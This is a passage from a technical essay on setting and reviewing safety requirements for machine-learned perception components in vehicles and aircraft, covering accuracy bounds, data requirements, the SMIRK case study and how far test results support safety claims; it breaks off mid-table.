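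To find the lowest acceptable accuracy, Shahbeigi and colleagues consider the probability that errors continue for 143 frames. Successive frames look alike, so an error in one makes an error in the next more likely. The researchers model this with a failure probability that grows by 5% from each frame to the next, and require the probability of errors continuing for all 143 frames to stay below 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. This gives a maximum error rate of 0.027 per frame, or an accuracy of at least 0.973.

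They don't print the formula, but multiplying the probabilities reproduces their figure. If the probability of an error is p in the first frame, 1.05p in the second and so on, then

p × 1.05p × 1.05²p × … × 1.05¹⁴²p = p¹⁴³ × 1.05¹⁰¹⁵³ = 6 × 10⁻¹⁰

and p is 0.027. The other bounds in the next table come from repeating this calculation with different assumptions, and do not appear in the paper.

| Assumption about successive frames | Highest permitted error rate per frame |
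|---|---|
| Errors are independent | 0.86 |
| Probability grows by 5% a frame but cannot exceed 1 | 0.24 |
| Probability grows by 5% a frame without a cap (matches the paper) | 0.027 |
| Probability grows by 10% a frame without a cap | 0.001 |

The cap matters because a probability cannot exceed 1. The factors start at 0.027 and grow by 5% a frame, so they pass 1 after about 75 frames, and the last one is 27. If this reconstruction is right, the published bound is nine times stricter than the growth model requires. That error is on the safe side, but it means the bound doesn't measure what it is supposed to measure.

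The accuracy requirement depends mainly on the growth rate, for which the paper gives no evidence, and hardly at all on the safety target for lane departures that it is meant to implement. Making that target of 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ a thousand times stricter lowers the bound by only 5%, because the calculation takes the 143rd root. Raising the growth rate from 5% to 10% lowers the bound by a factor of 27.

This also makes it easy to overlook a mistake in the units. If each stretch of 143 frames fails with a probability of 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, the roughly 2,500 stretches in an hour give 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ failures per hour, about 320 times the perception limit. The unpublished part of the derivation may explain the discrepancy. Correcting a units mistake here would change the bound only from 0.027 to 0.026, so nobody would notice the problem from the final number.

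### How long errors last

Engineers can measure how errors in successive frames are related instead of assuming a growth rate. Suppose a detector is wrong in 11.1% of frames, the most that the adopted accuracy of 0.889 allows, and its errors come in runs. In a simple model, each error has the same chance q of continuing into the next frame, so an average run lasts 1 ÷ (1 − q) frames. The probability that the detector is wrong in every frame of a given 143-frame stretch is then 0.111 × q¹⁴².

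If an average run lasts 8 frames, this comes to about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, the target. If an average run lasts 20 frames, it is 8 × 10⁻⁵, more than 100,000 times the target, even though both detectors have an accuracy of 0.889. The car moves 31 centimetres between frames, so 20 frames cover about 6 metres of road, and a patch of worn paint or the shadow of a bridge can easily be that long.

A developer should therefore report how long errors last as well as how often they occur. The simple model probably still underestimates the longest runs, because it gives a run the same chance of ending after 100 frames as after one. In a tunnel where the detector finds no markings, for example, the errors continue until the vehicle leaves the tunnel.

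### From the derived limit to the adopted ones

Shahbeigi and colleagues derive an accuracy of 0.973 but adopt 0.889, which raises the permitted error rate from 0.027 to 0.111, about four times the derived value. They say they balanced the derived figure against architectural mitigations and offline validation results, but they show neither. The lower accuracy may be defensible, since an error rate of 0.111 is within the bound of 0.24 that the growth model gives with a cap. But a reviewer can't accept it until someone names the mitigations and shows how much each contributes.

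The recall and precision limits combine the 0.027 with a second bound, which allows at most 0.798 of all frames to lack a detected marking, so that a run of 94 such frames is sufficiently unlikely. The second bound matches a calculation that treats frames as independent, since 0.798⁹⁴ is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. With the 5% growth used for the first bound, it would be 0.08. The two bounds thus appear to rest on contradictory assumptions about the same camera. Independence is also hard to defend for missing markings, because worn paint stays worn from one frame to the next.

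A detector can also meet the adopted limits without meeting the derived one. For example, a detector tested on 10,000 cases, 9,000 of which contain a marking, might find 8,200 of the markings, miss 800 and report 40 that don't exist. Its recall would be 0.911, its precision 0.995 and its accuracy 0.916, so it would meet all three adopted limits. But it would be wrong in 8.4% of cases, about three times the 2.7% that the derivation permits.

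Accuracy gives every error the same weight, as it did with the missed speed-limit signs. A marking reported too close to the car may make the car swerve away, so Shahbeigi and colleagues consider this error more dangerous than reporting a marking too far away. They recommend accounting for this difference when setting thresholds and planning validation.

The limit on position requires the average of the mean squared error to be below 0.66 m. The unit is wrong, since a squared error is in square metres, but even with the unit corrected, an average doesn't limit the error in individual frames. If the detected lane is 0.9 metres off in 150 consecutive frames and 0.1 metres off in the other 850, the mean squared error is only 0.13 m². The model easily meets its limit, but the car violates the perception requirement, which allows at most 143 frames with an error above 0.66 metres.

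The paper treats systematic failures separately because a probability limit offers no protection when certain inputs, or gaps in the training data, cause the same failure every time. Shahbeigi and colleagues require developers to eliminate such failures and to repeat the safety process after any reproducible failure in validation. This requirement is hard to apply literally because, as Pai (2025) points out in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, a trained model that no longer learns always gives the same output for the same input. Every error is then reproducible, and at an accuracy of 0.889 developers would have to repeat the process for one test case in nine. A workable rule would cover failures that recur under a condition someone can name, such as low sun on wet concrete.

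These objections concern a short conference paper that defers its full derivations to follow-up work, which may contain some of the missing steps. Anyone who wants to reuse the numbers should look for that work first. Unlike many requirement documents, the paper also references a written justification for each trace link. Readers can criticise the step from 0.973 to 0.889 only because the paper includes both numbers.

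### Twelve images of a sign

Pai derives a similar requirement for an aviation system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a No Entry sign, and states the independence assumption more openly. A malfunction would have minor consequences because the pilots are also looking out for signs, so the safety assessment permits 10⁻³ malfunctions per flight hour. Pai uses a fault tree, which breaks a failure down into its possible causes, to allocate part of this rate to the learned component. After an adjustment for the number of signs on a flight, the component may fail to confirm a sign in at most 2 × 10⁻⁴ of taxi operations.

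The component examines 12 images and confirms a sign if it detects one in at least 6 of them. It therefore fails if it misses the sign in 7 or more. If p is the probability of a miss in each image, and the images are independent, the probability of failure is

Σ C(12, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ᵏ, for k from 7 to 12

where C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k images out of 12. The result reaches 2 × 10⁻⁴ at p = 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1, for which the formula gives 5 × 10⁻⁵ and so leaves a margin of four.

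But the 12 images come from one video of one sign. Suppose that one sign in a hundred is dirty or in glare, and the detector misses it in 90% of images. If it misses the other signs in 9.2% of images, the average is still 10%, but it will fail to confirm almost every sign that is dirty or in glare. Those are about 1% of all signs, so the failure rate is about 50 times the permitted rate. If the detector always missed a sign in either all 12 images or none, the failure rate would be 10%, or 500 times the permitted rate.

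Pai acknowledges that the images aren't independent but argues that this does no harm as long as developers assume independence only to set the requirement, and then verify the component with realistic, dependent images. This is reasonable if the verification includes the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation, which Pai lists as a separate requirement. A tester who checks only the miss rate per image would accept the detector that overlooks dirty signs.

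### Collision severity and Shapley values

Position errors and missed objects affect safety differently, so it makes sense to derive their limits in different ways. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposition and Quantification of SOTIF Requirements for Perception Systems of Autonomous Vehicles*, do this for motorway driving. (SOTIF, the safety of the intended functionality, is the subject of ISO 21448.)

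Yu and colleagues base the limit on position error on the severity of the resulting collision. In their example, a car travels at 130 km/h behind one travelling at 80 km/h. If both brake at 6 m/s², the RSS formula gives a safe distance of 109 metres. If the car in front is closer than the software estimates, the rear car may hit it. They accept an impact at up to 50 km/h, which permits a position error of 17 metres. They then limit the velocity error to about 10 km/h so that it doesn't accumulate into a larger position error.

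The 17-metre limit therefore includes a judgement about acceptable injuries. The front car has stopped by the time of the impact, so the permitted error grows with the square of the impact speed. Accepting an impact speed of only 25 km/h would lower the limit to about 4 metres. The limit also depends on the driving model. Yu and colleagues tested three models in 334 cut-in situations from Chinese motorways. RSS and a model based on fuzzy logic avoided every collision. A UN regulation's model of a competent and careful driver had three collisions, although none of the real drivers had crashed. A developer whose planning software reacts less well than RSS needs stricter perception limits.

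For missed vehicles, the method divides the road ahead into bands of 25 metres. In each band, it multiplies the probability of a miss by the probability, estimated from traffic recordings, that a miss there would lead to a collision. The sum over all bands must stay below the system-level limit. This allows only 5.87 × 10⁻⁶ misses per hour at 25 to 50 metres, but 1.56 × 10⁻³ at 175 to 200 metres. A single limit for all distances would be too loose nearby or needlessly strict far away. The method leaves out false detections on the grounds that the car will brake for them and so run little risk of a collision. However, a car behind may not expect the braking.

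The last step divides a limit between components, here a camera detector and a lidar detector that supply the same tracker. Yu and colleagues use Shapley values, a game-theory measure of how much each member of a group contributes to a joint result. Suppose that improving the lidar detector alone prevents 30 misses, improving the camera detector alone prevents 10, and improving both prevents 35. The lidar detector contributes 30 if it is improved first and 25 if it is improved second, so its Shapley value is the average, 27.5. The camera detector's value is the average of 10 and 5, or 7.5, and the two values add up to 35.

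In their experiment, they varied the errors of both detectors and recorded how the tracker's errors changed. The lidar detector's miss rate affected the tracker's misses about eight times as much as the camera detector's did, so they allowed the lidar detector a miss rate of only 3.5%, compared with 9.7% for the camera detector. The calculation helps in deciding which component to improve first, and it doesn't require knowing how the tracker works inside.

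It is much weaker as evidence that the tracker is safe enough. Yu and colleagues measured a miss rate of 1.38 × 10⁻⁴ and concluded that it met the limit of 5.87 × 10⁻⁶. The measured number is larger, and it is a rate per frame while the limit is a rate per hour. At ten frames a second, the measured rate means about five missed frames an hour. Many of those would be harmless, because the limit was calculated for misses that last a whole second, but the paper doesn't convert one rate into the other. The Shapley values are also too coarse for such a small limit, because they have five decimal places and rounding alone could change the result by more than the limit.

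### Working back from the collision

Engineers can avoid much of this conversion by starting at the collision and working back to the detector. At each component, they ask which sequences of inputs would produce the dangerous output. This produces a causal fault tree whose events are patterns of errors, such as "nine or more missed frames in one approach", rather than single failures.

The driverless shuttle from the small town travels at 13 m/s, detects a person at 30 metres and takes half a second to react. On a dry road, it stops 11.2 metres short of the person. This example assumes that its detector processes ten frames a second, and that after a missed frame the shuttle coasts until the next detection and then brakes again immediately. Each missed frame adds at most 1.3 metres to the stopping distance, and less once the shuttle has slowed down. The shuttle can therefore miss any eight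 frames, consecutive or not, without reaching the person.

The tree for this hazard has a simple main branch:

1. The shuttle hits the person.
2. This requires that the brakes were off for more than 0.86 seconds longer than planned.
3. This requires that the tracker reported nobody in at least nine frames.
4. This requires that the detector missed the person in at least nine frames.

The fourth event includes every dangerous pattern of misses, but also some harmless cases, such as nine misses just before the shuttle stops or gaps that the tracker bridged. Including these cases keeps the requirement simple but makes it stricter than necessary. Other branches cover other causes, such as a speed sensor that reads too low and makes the shuttle brake too gently. Adding up the probabilities of the branches gives an upper limit on the probability of a collision, even if the causes are related.

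The developer can now limit how often nine or more misses occur in one approach, and test this on recorded approaches. The developer doesn't need a growth rate, because the recordings include any relation between frames. The same calculation shows how the limit on misses depends on conditions. On a wet road, the shuttle has only 2 metres to spare, so even a second missed frame could be dangerous.

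The choice of pattern still needs care. For instance, the lane detector must not go 94 consecutive frames without a detection. A detector that repeatedly misses 93 frames and then finds a marking in the next one meets this requirement, although it provides information only about 1% of the time. A limit on the total number of misses within a few seconds would exclude this behaviour.

Working backwards has two main drawbacks. The developer needs far more recordings than for a per-frame limit, because each approach counts as one test case, however many frames it contains. The engineers also need readable rules between the detector and the brakes. If a second neural network plans the path, they can only feed errors into it in a simulation and observe the results, which doesn't cover every pattern of errors.

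When a hazard depends on consecutive errors, a limit on how many can occur in a row is a better safety requirement than per-frame accuracy or recall. Those metrics are still useful as targets during training, when a team needs quick feedback, and Shapley values can help the team decide where to focus its effort.

### Questions to ask about a derived threshold

A reviewer who receives a number such as 0.889 can learn a lot about it with a spreadsheet and an afternoon.

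- What does the number count? The reviewer should write "per frame", "per approach" or "per hour" next to every figure in the derivation, and look for a conversion wherever the unit changes.
- Which input has the most influence on it? If the threshold barely changes when the safety target becomes ten times stricter, the evidence for the other inputs matters more than the target.
- Does every intermediate value make sense? Probabilities above 1 and squared errors in metres are easy to find once someone prints the intermediate steps.
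- Can a component pass every lower-level test and still break the requirement above? The reviewer should try to construct such a case from a few invented frames, with all the errors in a row.
- Do all the thresholds use the same assumptions? Two limits for one camera can't treat its frames as related in one case and independent in the other.
- Why does the adopted number differ from the derived one? Each mitigation that justifies a looser limit needs its own evidence, and the case should identify what happens to the limit if the mitigation fails.
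- Which other components does the number depend on? If someone shortens the time for which the tracker extrapolates, or replaces the planner, the detector's limit has to be calculated again.

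## Using data and partial specifications where low-level requirements cannot be written

A limit on how many pedestrians a detector may miss does not define what counts as a pedestrian. In conventional software, low-level requirements would define that before anyone wrote code, but nobody can write them for a pedestrian detector. Developers instead use labelled data, rules that cover part of the behaviour, comparisons with human sight, and lists of concepts from outside the data. Each replaces only part of the missing requirements, and a reviewer has to know which part each one replaces.

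### Why nobody can specify a pedestrian

A definition of "pedestrian" such as "a person on foot" leaves open whether to include someone on a kick scooter, a wheelchair user, a child in a pushchair or a passenger with one leg out of a taxi. Engineers can usefully settle such cases one at a time, but their decisions would describe people, and the detector receives only pixel values. A camera with 752 × 480 pixels delivers at least 360,960 values per frame, and nobody can state which combinations show a person. Shahbeigi and Hawkins call "pedestrian" an inherently unspecifiable concept for this kind of task. Banks and Ashmore (2019) write in *Requirements Assurance in Machine Learning* that if engineers could specify the exact behaviour, machine learning would arguably be the wrong choice for a safety-related system.

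Labelling doesn't remove the vagueness. The people who label images each decide where the concept ends, and the detector learns from their decisions. *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues, 2014) reports an experiment in which people labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart, and slides by Amershi (2016) give more detail. Nine machine-learning experts each labelled the same 200 pages. Their average consistency was 81.7%, so a typical expert changed about 37 labels.

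Carelessness probably doesn't explain this. For six of the nine people, the changes were significant on a test of symmetry, which compares changes in one direction with changes in the other. Someone who moved 18 pages into a category and 18 out would look merely inconsistent, but someone who moved 6 in and 30 out had narrowed her idea of the category. Kulesza and colleagues call this kind of change "concept evolution". A study of nine people and one kind of material is too small to predict the figure for street scenes, but the same thing could easily happen with wheelchairs and scooters.

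Inconsistent labels also limit what a test can show. Suppose a labeller applies a fixed concept but mislabels 10% of items, independently in each round. Two rounds of labels then agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of items, close to the experts' figure. A detector that matched the concept perfectly would score only 90% against either round, so it would fail a 93% requirement.

Chang, Amershi and Kamar (2017), in *Revolt*, find that complete written guidelines are often prohibitively expensive, even for concepts that look simple. They also consider it ineffective to screen out poor workers, because honest workers can interpret an incomplete guideline differently. Structured labelling lets people put doubtful items in named groups, such as "person on a scooter", and decide about each group later. *Agile Deliberation* describes a newer method for content moderators, which breaks a concept into sub-concepts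 and then shows the user borderline images to decide on. The method was evaluated in 18 sessions of 90 minutes each. A developer of a safety case should keep such decisions, because they are the closest the project will come to a written definition.

### Training data as the requirement

Banks and Ashmore propose treating the training data as an abstract form of the low-level requirements. They take the properties that low-level requirements must have under the aviation guidance DO-178C, such as accuracy and traceability, and translate them into nine areas where a developer needs confidence in the data.

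Their invented example is a drone that has to recognise when it has landed on rough ground, the same task that the Airbus logic had at Warsaw. A switch on the wheels wouldn't work there. A neural network instead classifies the drone as in the air, on approach, landing or landed, from its acceleration, height and airspeed. Six of the nine areas need new kinds of checks:

| The data should | In the drone example |
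|---|---|
| Relate to the intent of the high-level requirement | Engineers examine unusual landings individually to confirm that they are valid |
| Contain no bias | Recordings from a few kinds of weather introduce bias, and a program that generates more data from them amplifies it |
| Be sufficient | If some conditions have few landings, the operator avoids them until more data exist |
| Be correct in form and meaning | Values lie in the right ranges, and synthetic data follow the same distributions as real data |
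| Cover normal and abnormal behaviour | Some examples have a height reading of 100 feet while every other sensor indicates a landing |
| Be consistent | A very smooth landing in the wet can produce the signals of flight under the label "landing" |

The other three (conformity to standards, compatibility with the onboard computer, and verifiability) carry over mostly unchanged from conventional software, though Banks and Ashmore warn that direct verification may not be possible.

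The consistency check is especially useful because it can expose a design fault. If two situations produce the same four signals, the network cannot learn to tell them apart, and the drone needs another sensor. An engineer who reviewed only the network's accuracy might have kept adding data instead.

Banks and Ashmore say the nine areas are necessary but don't claim they are sufficient. A larger weakness is that examples don't specify how the system should treat inputs that fall between them. A written limit on airspeed covers every possible reading, whereas a labelled reading covers only itself and leaves the network's structure and the learning algorithm to determine the rest. The training data therefore cannot be the whole requirement, however good they are.

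### Data requirements at a pedestrian crossing

If the data stand in for requirements, somebody has to write requirements for the data. This is the third stage of AMLAS, the York process for learned components. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, give the procedure. Developers first write requirements on the model's performance and on the variations it must withstand. From these they derive data requirements of four kinds:

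- Relevance: the data represent the system's own sensors and surroundings.
- Completeness: they include the variations that the model has to withstand, in combination.
- Accuracy: errors in collecting, processing and labelling stay within stated limits.
- Balance: every class has enough examples.

The developers then collect three data sets, one for development, one for internal tests and one for independent verification. They check each set against the requirements and record why they consider the requirements adequate.

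Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020) worked through this in *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* for a self-driving car on British roads in daylight. The car must stop at a crossing if a pedestrian is crossing, and its detector must identify people on or within a metre of the crossing from 50 metres away. The researchers then checked JAAD, a public collection of street videos, against the data requirements they had derived.

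| Kind | One of the requirements | What the public data contained |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Crossings are of a type found on UK roads | Videos from North America and Eastern Europe, with no pelican crossings (the British kind with traffic lights) |
| Completeness | Distances extend to those at which the car must decide | Mostly pedestrians very close to the car |
| Accuracy | Each box drawn around a pedestrian contains the whole person and is at most 10% too large in any dimension | No account of how anyone checked the boxes |
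| Balance | No class or feature has too few examples | Little information on the number of examples for each feature |

The data also lacked fog, running pedestrians, people with disabilities and people with umbrellas. A reviewer can find these gaps without running the model. The test results also suggested gaps in the data. Gauerhof and colleagues measured a log-average miss rate (the share of missed pedestrians, averaged over a range of false-alarm settings) of 8% for unobstructed pedestrians 100 to 200 pixels tall and 47% for those 50 to 75 pixels tall. Small figures are usually far away, and the car has to decide while they are still at that distance. They are harder to detect in any data set, so the missing distances may explain only part of the difference.

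The snow results show why robustness cannot be inferred from a score alone. The miss rate for the small, unobstructed figures was lower in snow, at 39%. This is little evidence about driving through a snowstorm, because the snow was lying on the ground rather than falling, and most of the videos came from a single location.

All five completeness requirements in this example ask for a "sufficient range" of something, which leaves the reviewer to decide what is sufficient. Paterson and colleagues use stricter wording for a stop-sign detector, requiring data for every viable combination of six features, such as rain, glare and damage to the sign. But their settings allow up to 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations, and someone must still decide how many images each one needs. They acknowledge that how to justify the four kinds of data requirement from a safety perspective remains an open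 question.

### Rules that cover part of the behaviour

Engineers can't define a pedestrian completely, but they can state some things that are true of every pedestrian. Salay and Czarnecki (2019), whose work Shahbeigi and Hawkins summarise, call this partial specification and discuss how to use it at several stages of development. They want the language for these statements to be formal, to allow for uncertainty, and to suit the type of input. For camera images, one possibility is a jointed wireframe of the human body.

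Height gives a simpler rule. For a camera 752 pixels wide with a 45-degree field of view, a person's height in pixels is roughly 900 × real height ÷ distance, with both in metres. A 1.7-metre person appears 31 pixels tall at 50 metres. If the detector reports a pedestrian 100 pixels tall and the radar measures 50 metres, the object is about 5.6 metres tall and is more likely to be a figure on a billboard than a pedestrian. Developers can use the rule to find suspicious labels before training, to penalise impossible outputs during training, or to reject such outputs on the road.

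Such rules are better at catching false alarms than misses, because a missed pedestrian leaves no output to check. A rule about how detections change over time can catch some misses, but only if the detector has already found the person. For example, a person in open view 20 metres away can't disappear within a tenth of a second, so a detection that vanishes that quickly is evidence of an error.

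A partial specification can also define which errors matter. *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures* (2021) calls a detection safe if the predicted box strictly contains the labelled one. The usual measure, intersection over union, divides the area that two boxes share by the total area they cover, and a score of 0.5 often counts as a success. The two criteria can give different results. If the labelled box around a person is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, a prediction that covers only its upper half scores 0.5 and passes the usual test, but omits the person's legs. A prediction 60 pixels wide and 180 tall around the whole person scores 0.37 and fails, although it is safer.

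If the bounding boxes are often too small, a developer can enlarge them after detection instead of retraining the network, for instance by adding ten pixels on each side. This makes free road look occupied, and the criterion still depends on where the labeller drew the box. A partial specification therefore needs evidence that the component obeys its rules and an argument about what those rules leave out.

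### Human perception as the yardstick

Robustness requirements need a limit on how much an image can deteriorate before a failure is excusable. Hu and colleagues (2020), as Shahbeigi and Hawkins summarise them, base this limit on human performance. If a human driver can still detect an object after a geometric transformation of the image, the learned component should detect it too.

A developer could apply this by showing volunteers images of pedestrians at increasing angles of tilt. If the volunteers are right 98% of the time up to 30 degrees and their accuracy then drops sharply, the requirement might be that the detector also maintains its performance up to 30 degrees. The developer does not have to define a pedestrian, and the comparison with people suits a legal standard that refers to a careful human driver.

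But people and networks fail in different ways. A change to an image that no volunteer notices can alter a network's output, so the tests have to include changes that seem trivial to a person. Volunteers who study a still image also perform differently from drivers who have half a second to look through a wet windscreen. At night, human sight may be too low a standard for a car with lidar.

Paterson and colleagues want their stop-sign detector to be at least as capable in fog as a highly competent driver. In their illustrative graph, the detector fails its performance requirement once the simulated fog exceeds a level of 0.5. The graph compares the detector only with its own requirement. To complete the argument, someone also has to relate 0.5 to visibility in metres and measure how well highly competent drivers do at that visibility.

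### Benchmarks of domain concepts

A developer can also use sources outside the data set to describe what it should contain. *Toward requirements specification for machine-learned components* (Rahimi, 2019) proposes extracting a generally accepted benchmark for a concept such as "pedestrian" and using it to find gaps in the data set and the trained model. In a later framework by Barzamini and Rahimi (2022), a program searches texts about the domain for relevant concepts and their variations. It then compares these with the concepts present in the data set, and the difference is a measure of the data's quality. Shahbeigi and Hawkins found no other work that provides such a reference for comparison.

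Suppose the texts mention 40 variations of "pedestrian", such as people who run, carry umbrellas or push prams, and the data contain 31 of them. The coverage is 78%, but the list of the nine missing variations is more useful, because such a list could have revealed the missing umbrellas in the crossing example. The method depends on what people write about. Accident reports, for example, may often mention wheelchairs but never carnival costumes. A variation can also count as present when it occurs in only one image, so the developer still needs a requirement for a minimum number of examples.

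### SMIRK, an openly published case

Most developers keep their safety cases confidential, which makes it hard to see how these substitutes work together. One exception is SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency-braking system that runs only in a driving simulator. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues published its code, data and safety case in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022). They believe their work is the first comprehensive use of AMLAS by people other than its authors.

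SMIRK must brake "if and only if collision with a pedestrian on collision course is imminent". Borg and colleagues split this system requirement into two parts, one for each hazard. To avoid missing pedestrians, the recognition component must identify a pedestrian whenever the radar predicts a collision in under four seconds. To avoid braking for something else, it must reject false alarms that don't resemble the training data.

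These two requirements can conflict. A second network, the anomaly detector, compresses and reconstructs each image, and treats a large reconstruction error as a sign of unfamiliar input. A person in an unusual coat could produce such an error. SMIRK would then reject a real pedestrian and, because it never re-evaluates a rejected object, wouldn't brake for that person later either. The satisfaction argument has to address pedestrians who don't resemble the training data.

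For objects that trigger the four-second warning, the main thresholds are:

| Property | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93% within 80 m |
| Missed pedestrians | At most 7% within 50 m |
| False positives per image | At most 0.1% within 80 m |
| Consecutive frames | In 99% of five-frame sequences, at most one frame misses a pedestrian within 80 m |
| Position | Within 50 cm of the true position |
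| Speed | At least 10 frames per second |

Borg and colleagues took the 93% figure from an example in the AMLAS guidance and then checked in trials that it worked for SMIRK. This supports the figure less strongly than deriving it from the hazard would, because the trials show only that it was adequate in the conditions tested.

The operational design domain was deliberately very small: a rural road by day under an overhead sun, no other traffic, a maximum speed of 70 km/h, and at most one pedestrian, who must be upright. The data requirements follow the four AMLAS kinds but replace "sufficient" with explicit ranges, such as pedestrian speeds from standing still to running at 15 km/h. The simulator produced 616 scenarios for each of eight human figures, 4,928 in total, and 100 more with simple shapes such as cones and cubes. Even this small domain required 34 pieces of documentation and evidence.

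The split between training and verification data is stricter than usual. The detector was trained on three adult figures, and the verification data used three others: a businesswoman, a child and a construction worker. A random split would have put every figure in both sets, so the detector could have scored well by memorising them.

The team used 27,843 validation images to set the detector's confidence threshold at 0.448, which gave the permitted 0.1% false positives per image on the development data. The anomaly detector was so unreliable on close-up images that the team switched it off for objects within 10 metres, leaving one fewer safeguard against false alarms at that distance.

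The published list of scenarios shows a gap in the system tests. Six variables give 2,430 combinations of pedestrian, position and speed, which Borg and colleagues reduced to 25 scenarios that they describe as covering every pair of values. But six kinds of pedestrian and five walking directions form 30 pairs, and each scenario covers only one, so 25 scenarios cannot cover them all. Only one scenario has somebody walking straight towards the car, and that person is the businesswoman, so the child is never tested walking in that direction. Further tests randomly varied the numerical values by up to 10%, but this doesn't fill the gap.

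Borg and colleagues consider their evidence sufficient for the learned component in this setting, but state that nobody should ever use SMIRK in a real vehicle. They found that simulated data especially limit the value of the negative examples, because a detector that ignores cones and cubes may still brake for a real dustbin. They also found detection results hard to interpret. In one image, the predicted box scored only 0.3 and counted as a false positive, although it contained a pedestrian and braking would have been right.

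### When training and test data share an omission

SMIRK's data are supposed to include every type of pedestrian in its operating domain. Borg and colleagues took those types from the simulator's catalogue, which has no wheelchair users, girls or female road workers. The data can therefore satisfy the completeness requirement while omitting many kinds of people, and every test that uses the same catalogue will have the same gaps.

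The central objection to using data as a requirement is that a detector can score well on the data and still fail on cases that are missing or rare in it. If neither the training set nor the test set contains a wheelchair user, a pedestrian detector might miss every wheelchair user it encounters and still score 100% on the test set. More data from the same source doesn't help, and neither does a careful random split, which only makes the two sets more alike. Even if the test set is representative and wheelchair users are 0.2% of pedestrians, a set of 10,000 pedestrians contains only 20 of them, and missing all 20 lowers recall by 0.2 percentage points.

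AMLAS partly answers the objection with independent verification data. Paterson and colleagues advise collecting this data with an adversarial mindset and including more difficult cases than normal operation would produce. For example, the number of wheelchair users in the data could rise from twenty to 2,000, with their results reported separately. SMIRK also had separate organisations for development and verification. But independent teams can still share a data source, as the SMIRK teams shared a simulator, and adversarial testers must think of a difficult case, such as wheelchair users, before they can collect pictures of it.

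Gauerhof and colleagues suggest generating synthetic images of missing weather and lighting conditions, but this has the same limit, because it only fills gaps that somebody has already identified. Detecting unfamiliar inputs during operation doesn't require anyone to identify the gaps beforehand, but the vehicle must then respond safely. When SMIRK detects an unfamiliar object, it ignores it, which is the wrong response if the object is a person.

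Conventional software has this problem too. The tests of the airspeed software missed the frozen sensor because they came from requirements with the same omission. But an expert can read a page of requirements and notice what is missing, which nobody can do with SMIRK's 185 gigabytes of images. Written data requirements let an expert notice some of what the data lacks, provided that the requirements come from accident records, disability groups or a benchmark of concepts rather than from an inventory of the data.

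Given this objection, a high test score cannot show that the data are complete. The case can still make the narrower claim that the data contain enough of every item on a list, if it explains where the list came from. A reviewer can judge that claim by checking the list's origin and whether the people who compiled it had looked at the data first.

### Aviation and road-vehicle standards

Approval of conventional aviation software depends on low-level requirements, so learned components need an explicit replacement for them. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls its replacement learning assurance. Developers specify the conditions in which the learned component will operate, write requirements for its data, keep the training, validation and test sets separate, and document the training. They must also show that the model generalises to new data and remains stable under small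 changes in its input. They verify the trained model, then verify it again after implementing it on the aircraft's computer.

The second verification can follow conventional practice more closely. Once training has ended, the model is a fixed calculation. Its structure and weights specify exactly what the code must compute, so they can serve as low-level requirements. They do not show that the calculation recognises runways or other aircraft, so the case for that has to rest on the evidence about data and training.

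EASA published proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025 and invited comments until February 2026. The proposal shows what the agency intends to accept, but applicants can't yet rely on it as a rule. In 2025, the aviation standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE were still drafting ARP6983/ED-324, a joint process standard for models that learn from labelled data before entering service and stay fixed afterwards. An applicant should agree with the authority at the start on which version of each document applies.

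For road vehicles, the nearest equivalent is ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster and with less consensus than a full standard. It supplements the existing standards on faults and on insufficient performance with requirements for AI components, their data and the assurance argument. Paterson and colleagues list it among the industry guidance that AMLAS has supported. A carmaker that uses it has more freedom than an aircraft manufacturer to choose its own evidence, but also has more to justify. Under either approach, the developer still has to settle definitions, such as whether someone on a kick scooter counts as a pedestrian.

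## Judging how far test results support the system-level claim

Suppose the pedestrian detector on the driverless shuttle finds 39,800 of the 40,000 pedestrians in its test set. Its recall is 99.5%, above the required 98%, so it passes. The top-level claim in the assurance case is that the shuttle is acceptably unlikely to hit anyone. A reviewer who accepts the pass as evidence for that claim also accepts several premises about the test.

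### Five premises behind a passed test

Herd and Burton (2024), in *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, express the inference as an approximate equality:

share of test inputs with property P ≈ share of operating inputs for which guarantee G holds

P is something a tester can measure, such as "the detector reports the labelled person". G is what the system has to ensure, such as "the shuttle does not hit the person". The right-hand side also weights each input by how often it occurs in operation. Assurance uncertainty here means not knowing how much the two sides differ. The difference is small if five premises hold.

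| Premise | How it fails | How the failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| The metric tracks the hazard | Recall counts a miss at 60 metres the same as one at 10 metres | Detectors with equal recall cause different numbers of near misses |
| The tests represent operation | The route has more fog than the test set | Recall varies widely between conditions, and operating logs contain a different mix of them |
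| The labels are right | Labellers overlook the same dark figures as the detector | A second team, or a lidar recording, finds people without a label |
| Failures are not clustered | All 200 misses belong to two people | Misses share a person, a place or a time of day |
| Nothing has changed since | The team retrains the model or fits a new camera | Cases that used to pass now fail |

The inference from test results to the system-level claim depends on all five conditions. If a reviewer is 95% sure of each one, the doubts can add up to 25%, so confidence that all five hold could be as low as 75%.

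The importance of the label premise is easy to underestimate because a test cannot count a missed detection if the person was never labelled. Suppose the labellers overlooked 300 people in dark clothes and the detector missed 240 of them. The true recall is then 39,860 out of 40,300, or 98.9%, and the number of misses has more than doubled, from 200 to 440.

A test provides weaker evidence when its cases are clustered. Suppose the 40,000 cases are 400 people filmed for 100 frames each, and the detector missed two of those people in all their frames. The failure rate is still 0.5%, but the 95% upper limit is 1.6% because there are 400 independent cases. With 40,000 independent cases, it would be less than 0.6%.

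### Equal recall, unequal danger

In this invented comparison, two detectors each find 995 of 1,000 people.

| Distance | People in the test | Missed by A | Missed by B | Chance that a miss leads to a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 m | 200 | 1 | 4 | 1 in 10 |
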